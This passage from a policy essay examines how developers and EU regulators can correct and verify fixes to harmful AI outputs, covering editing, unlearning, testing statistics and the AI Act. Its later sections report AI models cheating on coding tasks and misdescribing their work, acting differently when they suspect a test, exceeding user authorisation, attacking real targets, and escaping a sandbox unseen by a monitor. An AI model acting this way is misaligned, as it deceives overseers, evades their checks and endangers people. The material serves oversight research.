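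Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods under more realistic conditions. They edited Llama 2 7B to correct questions it had answered wrongly, then asked it those questions in the ordinary way. It got 38.5% right on average, against about 96% in earlier work, and the methods ranged from 1.2% to 61.1%. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded and cut off the response at the length of the correct answer. This hid many cases in which the model started well and then went wrong. When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10%.

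Even a successful edit may not carry over to related facts. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods score below 50% on average in tests on the consequences of the edited fact. The chatbot might stop saying that the man went to prison but still describe him as a former inmate.

Studies disagree about how much an edit damages unrelated facts. Yang and colleagues found that a single edit did little damage. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that an edited model still answered correctly on only about 80% of the unrelated facts it had previously known with confidence. Their main experiments used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, so this result may not hold for current systems. Studies disagree less about large numbers of edits. According to the summary of earlier studies in *KLOD* (2026), models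 may forget earlier edits and get worse at other tasks as edits accumulate. This is a serious limit because a popular chatbot could receive thousands of complaints about false statements.

Wen and Zhang also trained the edited models on unrelated material, and the edited facts disappeared more often than facts from the original training. When they left the first 40 of the model's 48 layers unchanged, the edits lasted as well as other knowledge. A developer can therefore protect a correction if whoever trains the model next knows where the correction is.

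Unlearning, a more ambitious approach, aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain training data, or that lacks a certain ability. The strict version requires the model to be indistinguishable from one trained without the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for large language models. Developers therefore use approximations, which *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts by whether they are meant to remove the knowledge or only to suppress its effects.

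Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, designed an experiment to distinguish removing a model's knowledge from suppressing it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical in both languages, so that the bilingual model seemed to have forgotten Korean by any test of behaviour. When both models were then given some Korean training, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English one learned it, which showed that it had retained the knowledge. An arithmetic experiment, in which the model was supposed to forget multiplication and division, gave the same result.

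The researchers also found a better method, which was to train a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the model that had "forgotten" the unwanted abilities. The new network learned the wanted abilities, and it relearned the unwanted ones about as slowly as a model that had never had them. A variant that takes less computation only partly scrambles the old weights before the imitation begins. It matched retraining from scratch on carefully selected data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The clearest results come from very small models, though the method also helped on a more realistic test of hazardous knowledge.

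Whether suppression is enough depends on who can train the model afterwards. If a model runs only on the company's servers and nobody else can alter it, knowledge that never appears in an output does little harm. If customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights, suppressed knowledge may come back.

### Retraining, and faults that return in the next version

Retraining from scratch lets a developer remove the material that taught the model a harmful ability, but it also changes the rest of the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that leaving out whole fields of science can keep knowledge of them out of a model fairly durably, while leaving out toxic text does not reliably prevent toxic behaviour. One project used less than 1% of the model's training computation to select the data, but it discarded many harmless documents. Nobody can yet predict reliably which abilities a model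 will develop from the material that remains. For example, a photo-editing model trained without nude images may still be able to approximate nudity from what it learned from pictures of swimwear and anatomy drawings.

Companies often replace their models anyway, and each new version can fix old faults or reintroduce them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond what its user has authorised when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards of the finished product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Comparing two whole models can't show which change in training produced the improvement.

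A new version of a model can behave worse than the one it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, to see whether an AI agent would break rules to reach a goal. Violations fell in five families and rose in four, with the clearest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9). *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy while causing it to get wrong some questions it used to answer correctly, and that no single warning sign identifies those questions in advance.

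Correcting a fault is harder when the next model is already in training. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblins, so it released a model that it knew still had the fault. A duty to correct only the version someone complained about could expire within months, when the company replaces that version. A duty that covers every successor has to allow for models already in training, perhaps by accepting a filter or an instruction until the following version is ready.

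### Open-weight models

All of these fixes work only if the company controls the copy people use. With an open-weight model, it often doesn't. People who download the weights run them on their own computers, where the company cannot switch off a feature, rewrite the instructions, require a filter or install a new version. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI could roll back, with the same company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI could take it down, but copies already downloaded would still work.

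People can also alter their copies and pass them on. They have trained thousands of modified text models to drop their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The original developer may not know who made a particular version or who uses it.

After release, a developer can still withdraw the faulty version from the sites that host it, publish a corrected one and tell users why they should switch. This will probably persuade many businesses, which have their own reasons to avoid a known fault, but few people who want the harmful output. The developer can also enforce its usage policy against violators it can identify, collect reports of incidents, and support methods for tracing which model a modified copy came from.

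A developer can do much more before release. Casper and colleagues recommend selecting training data carefully, training models in ways that make safeguards harder to remove, and staging the release, so that the developer offers limited access first and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers must assess the range of modified versions others might create, not only the model they plan to release. However, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, called risk mitigation for open-weight models immature, and the 2026 framework says that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of possible modifications.

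A business that runs an open-weight model as a public service is better placed than the model's maker to correct harmful outputs, because it controls its own copy. It can add a filter immediately and install a corrected version when one becomes available, even if it could never afford to retrain the model. A law can reasonably require that business to correct harmful outputs, but after release it can require little more from the maker than a corrected version and a warning.

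## How to check that a harmful output has been corrected

A clean result from repeating the request that led to the complaint proves little about whether a repair worked, because the model's outputs are partly random. If the photo editor undressed the classmate in 1 of every 50 attempts, a single rerun would come back clean 98% of the time without any repair, and 50 reruns would all come back clean 36% of the time. Repeating the same request also can't show whether the company has blocked only that photograph or that wording.

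### The defect as a family of requests

The regulator therefore has to define the defect as a family of requests before anyone tests the repair. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a suitable formal definition that combines a distribution of inputs with a property that each output either has or lacks. The distribution determines which requests count and how often each kind occurs, and the property determines which outputs are failures.

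The table gives four families that a regulator could choose after the complaint about the classmate's picture.

| Family of requests | What the company can do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reported photograph with the reported wording | Block that combination | Any new wording gets through |
| Any request to undress the classmate | Block pictures of her | The rest of her class has no protection |
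| Any request to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image | Retrain, filter or remove the feature, then measure the failure rate | Someone has to rule on borderline cases, such as swimwear |
| Any request that could lead to a harmful image | Nothing short of closing the tool | Nobody can list or sample all such requests, so no test can show compliance |

Even within a sensible family of test requests, the failure rate depends on the mix. Suppose a filter stops every blunt request, such as "remove her clothes", and half of the disguised ones. The failure rate is 0.5% if 1% of the test requests are disguised, and 25% if half of them are. The regulator therefore needs to either prescribe the mix or set a separate limit for each kind of request. Separate limits stop a company from hiding a bad result in an average, as China's 90% pass mark allows, but each limit needs its own full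 set of tests. The company also shouldn't see the exact test requests in advance, since it could block them one by one.

### How many tests it takes

If the repaired editor fails each request independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *n* tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators require it for side effects not observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety.

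| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Harmful outputs a day at that rate, with 100 million relevant requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 |

To show that a service of this size produces at most about one harmful output a day, testers would need to send three times as many requests as its customers do in a day.

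To be fairly sure of passing, a company needs a model whose failure rate is well below the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the model has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. The regulator could allow one failure and raise the number of tests to about 47,400, which gives the same confidence and lets the same model pass 92% of the time.

The regulator also has to count every attempt at the test. A model that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 has a 5% chance of a clean run each time the company repeats the whole test. After 14 repeats, the company is more likely than not to have at least one clean run it could submit.

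Sometimes the company only has to show that a repair made things better. For failure rates *p*₁ before the repair and *p*₂ after it, the number of tests of each version is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of finding a difference if the repair did nothing (5% significance), and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power). If a repair cuts the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, detecting the improvement takes about 10,600 tests of each version, with about 11 failures expected from the old version and one from the new. Detecting a drop to only 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 tests of each, because smaller improvements are harder to distinguish from chance. OpenAI's drop in forbidden sexual images, from 2.07% to 0.52%, would have taken about 830 tests of each version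 to detect.

Showing that the new version fails less often than the old one doesn't show that its failure rate is below a given limit. Even if the new version passed all 10,600 tests, that would show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 3,500.

### What the sums assume

The tests have to be independent, and repeating a few requests many times doesn't achieve this. Suppose 1 wording in 1,000 produces a fake nude 10% of the time and the other wordings never do, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Two testers each run 30,000 tests. The first tries 30,000 different wordings once each and has a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The second tries 300 wordings 100 times each and has a 74% chance of seeing none, because the sample will probably not include a wording that produces fake nudes.

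The test requests also have to resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial with real users can help with this but do not account for changes over time. Requests could change quickly if people who want fake nudes share the wordings that work.

Finally, someone has to judge the outputs correctly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that "zero events" in a drug study means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a judge catches only half of the harmful outputs, 30,000 apparently clean tests put the failure rate below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. An automatic judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless picture in 1,000 would also report about 30 failures in 30,000 tests of a model that produced no harmful pictures, so people have to check what it flags.

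Outputs are especially hard to judge when a model misdescribes its own work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's model cheated on programming tasks, and at first dismissed some of the cheating flagged by an automatic grader as false alarms because the model's explanations seemed so honest. peralice then found that the explanations gave different numbers from the ones in the code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and warned that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Two competent testers could therefore get different results from the same outputs.

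### When the model suspects a test

All of these sums assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs of one test that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

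The 96% doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and may believe it without acting differently. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. But after this result, a tester can't assume that a model mistakes a test for real use, and needs some evidence that the suspicion doesn't change its behaviour.

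Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for cases where the model's suspicion that it was being tested shaped a concrete choice. The investigator found this in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed or in which direction.

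Experiments conflict on whether models behave better when they know they are being tested. In a quick, tentative experiment, peralice found that telling Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut its cheating on one task from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. An obvious test of Fable 5.2 could therefore have understated its cheating rate by a factor of about five.

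Hsu and Arnesen's OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found the opposite bias. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model whose harmful output has been corrected may therefore still fail a poorly designed test.

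A tester can measure how much hints of a test change a model's behaviour by sending the same requests with and without them, and by comparing the results with a sample of real use. If the gap is large, a clean test result is weak evidence that the harmful output has been corrected, but a bad result is still evidence of a problem. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

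Test awareness probably matters less for a simple image generator, which doesn't reason about its situation before it draws, than for chatbots and agents.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Since 30,000 tests can be expensive and 300 million are infeasible, researchers have looked for ways to use small samples to estimate how often rare failures occur. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each request in a test set is to cause a failure, which is more informative than a single harmless answer. They then look at the highest probabilities. The highest probability rises in a fairly regular way as the number of requests grows, so they can extend the trend to more requests than they tested.

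For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests fails 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest of 1,000 fails 1 time in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes it will do so again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The exponent would then be 2.25 at 10,000 requests and about 1.7 at 100,000, where the riskiest request would fail about 1 time in 50. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test set.

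They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest request were too low 34% of the time. The simulated users also didn't adapt their requests after a refusal, whereas a determined user would. A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether to investigate further, but it is too imprecise to prove compliance with a limit of 1 in 10,000.

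Another approach, called importance sampling, is to test dangerous requests far more often than they occur and then correct for the imbalance. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to the photo editor asks for a sexual image, and all the failures come from these. If the editor fails on 1% of them, its failure rate across all requests is 1 in 100,000, and a few hundred well-chosen tests give a rough estimate of that rate. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the tester knows how common the dangerous requests are and where failures occur.

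Wu and Hilton tried automated versions of this on tiny models, looking for single words that a model produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs and checked the results against about 4 billion runs. Importance sampling beat both ordinary sampling and methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. But a one-word output is much easier to define than a sexual image, and the models had at most four layers.

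Finding realistic examples of a rare failure is also hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of training a model to generate them, by cost, realism and the variety of failures covered. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which collects genuine failures by ordinary sampling and fine-tunes the original model on them. But if a failure occurs once in a million outputs, collecting even a few takes millions of samples.

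### Monitoring real use

A company that hosts its own model can instead check real use by drawing a random sample of the relevant requests that arrived after the repair and having reviewers look for harmful outputs. The same formulas apply, nobody has to guess what users will ask, and the model is less likely to respond as if it were being tested. A service with 100 million relevant requests a day can collect a sample of 30,000 in 26 seconds, though reviewing the outputs takes about 83 hours at ten seconds each. A small service with 100 relevant requests a day would need 300 days to collect the sample, so a regulator might have to accept a weaker limit or artificial tests from a small company.

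When relevant requests are rare, the company first has to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large search of this kind, though it covered the company's internal test and training records rather than customers' chats. After Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, which suggests that reviewers should also sample the records that the first scan doesn't flag.

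A fall in the number of harmful outputs doesn't prove that a repair worked, since users may have stopped making the requests that led to them. Reviewers need the rate of harmful outputs among relevant requests, and preferably a comparison. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a similar problem in a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they included a similar number of patients who had not received it. An AI company can make a cleaner comparison by running the same real requests through the old and new versions, without showing anyone the extra outputs.

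Complaints are a poor substitute for either. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. A person shown in a fake nude may never learn that it exists. Complaints are still useful for discovering new kinds of failure.

Monitoring is less reliable for agents, which can do harm through a long series of actions. AISI switched off Mythos 5.2's safeguards and tested whether it could break out of a simulated restricted environment while another program watched its actions but not its written reasoning. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of the model's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. *Evidence & Trends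 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report on this work, reports that some of the properties that help monitors are weakening faster than expected.

It makes sense to require a test before the company switches the feature back on and monitoring afterwards, because monitoring detects a failed repair only after the tool has produced more fake nudes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should centre on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling, with less weight on tests before release. That argument is persuasive for failures too rare for tests to find.

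### Who does the checking

The provider is the easiest choice to run the tests, because it already has the old and new versions, the usage records and the staff. But it also has the strongest reason to choose an easy family of requests, stop after a run with no harmful outputs and judge doubtful pictures in its own favour. A regulator can limit this by fixing the family of requests and the number of tests in advance and requiring the provider to keep every result.

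An outside auditor has less reason to be lenient, but often works on the company's terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims on METR's behalf, using only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to two versions of the model and to its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. An auditor who checks a correction should be free to publish a bad result. The auditor also needs the product as it was before and after the correction, with filters in place, and should run some tests from ordinary customer accounts, because a provider could apply stricter filters to an account it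 recognises as the auditor's.

The prospect of outside review can improve a company's own checks. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic found the records that its first search had missed.

Outsiders without special access can still prove that a repair failed, as Reuters did by retesting Grok. If a company says its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and a reporter gets two fake nudes from 50 requests in the same family, the chance of getting that many if the company is right is at most about 1 in 800. But 50 requests are too few to prove that a repair worked, because even 50 clean results would only put the rate below about 6%.

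A regulator with access to usage records can draw its own sample of real requests, so it doesn't depend on the company's choice of tests. This requires legal powers, technical staff and strict limits on who may see customers' private conversations and pictures. To reduce its own work, the regulator could let the company judge 30,000 outputs and then recheck a random 300 of those judgements. If it found no mistakes, the company's overall error rate would probably be below 1%. But harmful outputs are rare, so the sample might not contain any. The regulator would therefore also have to add known harmful pictures to the outputs being judged, to see how many the company's reviewers catch.

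## The EU AI Act: duties set by intended purpose

A regulator can order tests and repairs only from companies that the law covers. The AI Act, which became law in the European Union (EU) in 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and it classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Photo editing is not a high-risk use, so the photo editor that makes fake nudes of a classmate is not a high-risk system, no matter how often it makes them. A separate ban on systems that generate such images took effect on 2 December 2026.

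### How the Act sorts systems

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires some transparency from systems such as chatbots, and does not regulate the rest. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. Before release, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements.

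Most high-risk systems are classified that way because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can declare a listed system not high-risk if it creates no significant risk and performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural step or preparation for someone else's assessment. This exception never covers systems that profile people. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that under draft guidelines from the European Commission, an AI agent is assessed as a whole, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a hiring agent into harmless steps.

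An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. The products covered include medical devices and lifts.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a part counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Software that adjusts a lift's motor to save electricity has no safety purpose, but it still counts if a malfunction could make the lift move too fast.

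The original Act's definition, quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), already covered dangerous failures. The amendment mainly narrowed the part about purpose, excluding AI that a company uses solely for convenience, efficiency or similar ends, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a dangerous component a "performance optimiser". This is close to regulating by behaviour, although the provider has to judge the danger before anything has gone wrong. Annex III has no equivalent rule, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a wrong answer could hurt someone.

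### What the provider's documents decide

The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use. The provider classifies its own system under the authorities' supervision. Because most of the evidence comes from the provider's own documents, it can try to avoid the high-risk rules by stating in those documents that high-risk uses are excluded.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to limit this. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for office work, and a recruiter asks it to rank 200 CVs.

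| How the company presents the assistant | Result under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Suitable for any office task, with no consistent limits | High-risk |
| The terms of service forbid high-risk uses, but a sales video shows a recruiter ranking applicants | High-risk |
| All the materials clearly and concretely exclude high-risk uses | Not high-risk |

The draft applies the first result "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Paul, Weiss interpret this broadly and warn that a ban in the terms of service won't help if the documentation or marketing makes such uses feasible and foreseeable. Under the draft, however, a ban in the terms fails only where the provider's overall presentation effectively provides for or promotes the forbidden uses. A provider that sincerely excludes hiring throughout its materials could probably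 keep its assistant out of the high-risk class, even if it knows that some recruiters ignore the exclusion.

These guidelines are a draft. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

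If the company has excluded hiring from the assistant's intended uses and an employer uses it for hiring anyway, the legal duties may move to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The employer would then have to correct a model that it did not train and probably can't change.

The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help in such cases by sharing documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But it exempts a provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. By excluding hiring, the company therefore avoids both the high-risk duties and the obligation to help an employer who takes them on. Another clause requires suppliers of general-purpose models to have a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk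 system on technical help, but the amendment does not explain how that fits with the exemption.

### General-purpose models and duties based on capability

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when it was still reasonable to expect most AI systems to have an identifiable purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein and colleagues point out that general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT are hard to fit into any of the Act's risk categories. One option was to treat every general-purpose model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring or policing. That would have put the same requirements on a model whether people used it to write poems or to assess asylum claims.

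In June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed duties for developers that would apply whatever the final use. Several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, opposed this approach in negotiations that autumn, and the two sides compromised in December. The final Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and covers such models in a separate chapter.

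According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Most must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model.

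Providers of models with the most advanced capabilities have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour from it, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures.

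These duties apply even if the provider has declared no high-risk purpose and nobody has been harmed. Training computation is a convenient threshold because a provider can measure it before release, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider for refusing, by up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026. A recall would not remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

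The Commission has started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response, according to a November report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same newsletter describes an open letter from several civil society groups and others that urged EU leaders to use the Act's full range of powers, including removing models from the market. The letter also complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their evaluation results.

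The rules on systemic risk are poorly suited to individual complaints. One fake nude of a classmate would not justify withdrawing a model, although a model that produced thousands a week might pose a large enough risk. The provisions for individual systems are therefore more relevant to the ordinary case, where someone reports a harmful output and wants it corrected.

### What happens after a high-risk system goes wrong

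Suppose a company's hiring tool ranks women who have taken career breaks below equally qualified men. The company should discover this through its monitoring plan. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers, the people and organisations that use the system in their own work. Complaints would reveal little, because rejected applicants rarely see how the tool ranked them.

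The company may then have to report a serious incident under Article 73. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which could include discrimination in hiring. The company must report as soon as it finds a likely causal link to its system, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance on these reports is also still a draft, according to a list kept by Latvia's central bank.

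The company must investigate the incident, but it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. A hurried repair could destroy the evidence, so the company should first save a copy of the faulty version. It will also need that copy to test whether the repair worked.

Article 20 contains the correction duty. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider chooses the method. The article sets no maximum failure rate for the corrected system and no test for whether the correction worked.

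Non-compliance triggers this duty, and a tool can cause harm while complying with the Act. The Act requires accuracy appropriate to the intended purpose, and the provider has to state the level in its instructions. Suppose the provider states that the tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants, and it does. If 3% is acceptable for a hiring tool, those rejections alone don't require a correction. The company would have more trouble defending the ranking of women with career breaks, because the Act requires providers to look for bias in their data and correct it.

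If the company does nothing, a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, can intervene. Under Article 79 it can evaluate any AI system it has reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not the system is high-risk. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system. Fifteen working days is seldom enough to retrain and properly test a model, so companies would often respond first with a temporary fix or a withdrawal.

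Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The authority can require the company to remove the risk within a set period, without having to prove that the company broke a rule. It could use this power against the tool with the 3% error rate if it concluded that the errors endangered applicants' rights.

| Step | Systems covered | Role of purpose | Role of behaviour |
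|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan (Article 72) | High-risk | Determines whether the provider needs a plan | None at first; the plan then records behaviour |
| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | High-risk | Determines who must report | Harm linked to the system triggers the report |
| Correction by the provider (Article 20) | High-risk | Determines who has the duty and what level of accuracy is adequate | Matters if it reveals a breach |
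| Order by an authority (Article 79) | Any AI system | Determines which requirements apply | A risk triggers the evaluation, but the order requires a breach |
| Order against a compliant system (Article 82) | High-risk | Determines whether the article applies | A risk is enough |

Intended purpose determines whether a system is covered in every row except Article 79, and even there it determines which rules apply to the system. An authority that evaluated the photo editor would find few requirements to enforce, apart from the new ban and the rules on labelling AI-generated images. The Act has a reasonable behaviour-based procedure for correcting high-risk systems, but almost no such procedure for most other systems.

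The Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, will supervise many of the best-known products. The 2026 amendment gave it sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the AI Office finds a breach, it can order the company to take the necessary measures within a reasonable period, and can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

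The company must then send a description of the measures it has taken, but the amendment does not require it to show that they worked. The AI Office could test the correction itself, because it can order access to the system and appoint independent experts. The Office can also accept binding commitments instead of finding a breach, and reopen the case if the company breaks them or has supplied misleading information.

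### Whether a corrected system is still the same system

A correction to a high-risk system can count as a "substantial modification", in which case the Act treats the system as new and requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

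To illustrate the difficulty, Ferrario describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month and adds constraints to reduce age bias. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians consider it a different one and want a full reassessment.

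Regulators should want providers to reduce age bias, but doing so may count as a substantial modification. This is especially likely when the fault was unexpected, because the provider probably did not plan the repair. Ferrario warns that vague rules may encourage companies to exploit the ambiguity to avoid reassessment. A company might add a filter because it looks like a small change, even where retraining would correct the fault better.

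A good reply to this objection is that the Act exempts changes the provider has planned and assessed in advance, and a provider can plan for faults in general. For example, its original assessment can include a plan to retrain the system when error rates differ too much between age groups, and to test the result in a specified way. Ferrario doubts that anyone could anticipate all permissible changes, especially to generative systems, but a provider can make common repairs easier without anticipating every change.

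A new assessment may also be less of a burden than it sounds. According to the amendment, outside assessment of systems on the Annex III list currently concerns only biometric systems. The maker of a hiring tool therefore assesses its own system, which takes time and paperwork but no waiting for an outside body. For lifts and medical devices, though, an outside assessor may be involved. Checking the whole system after a major repair is also sensible, because retraining can introduce new faults.

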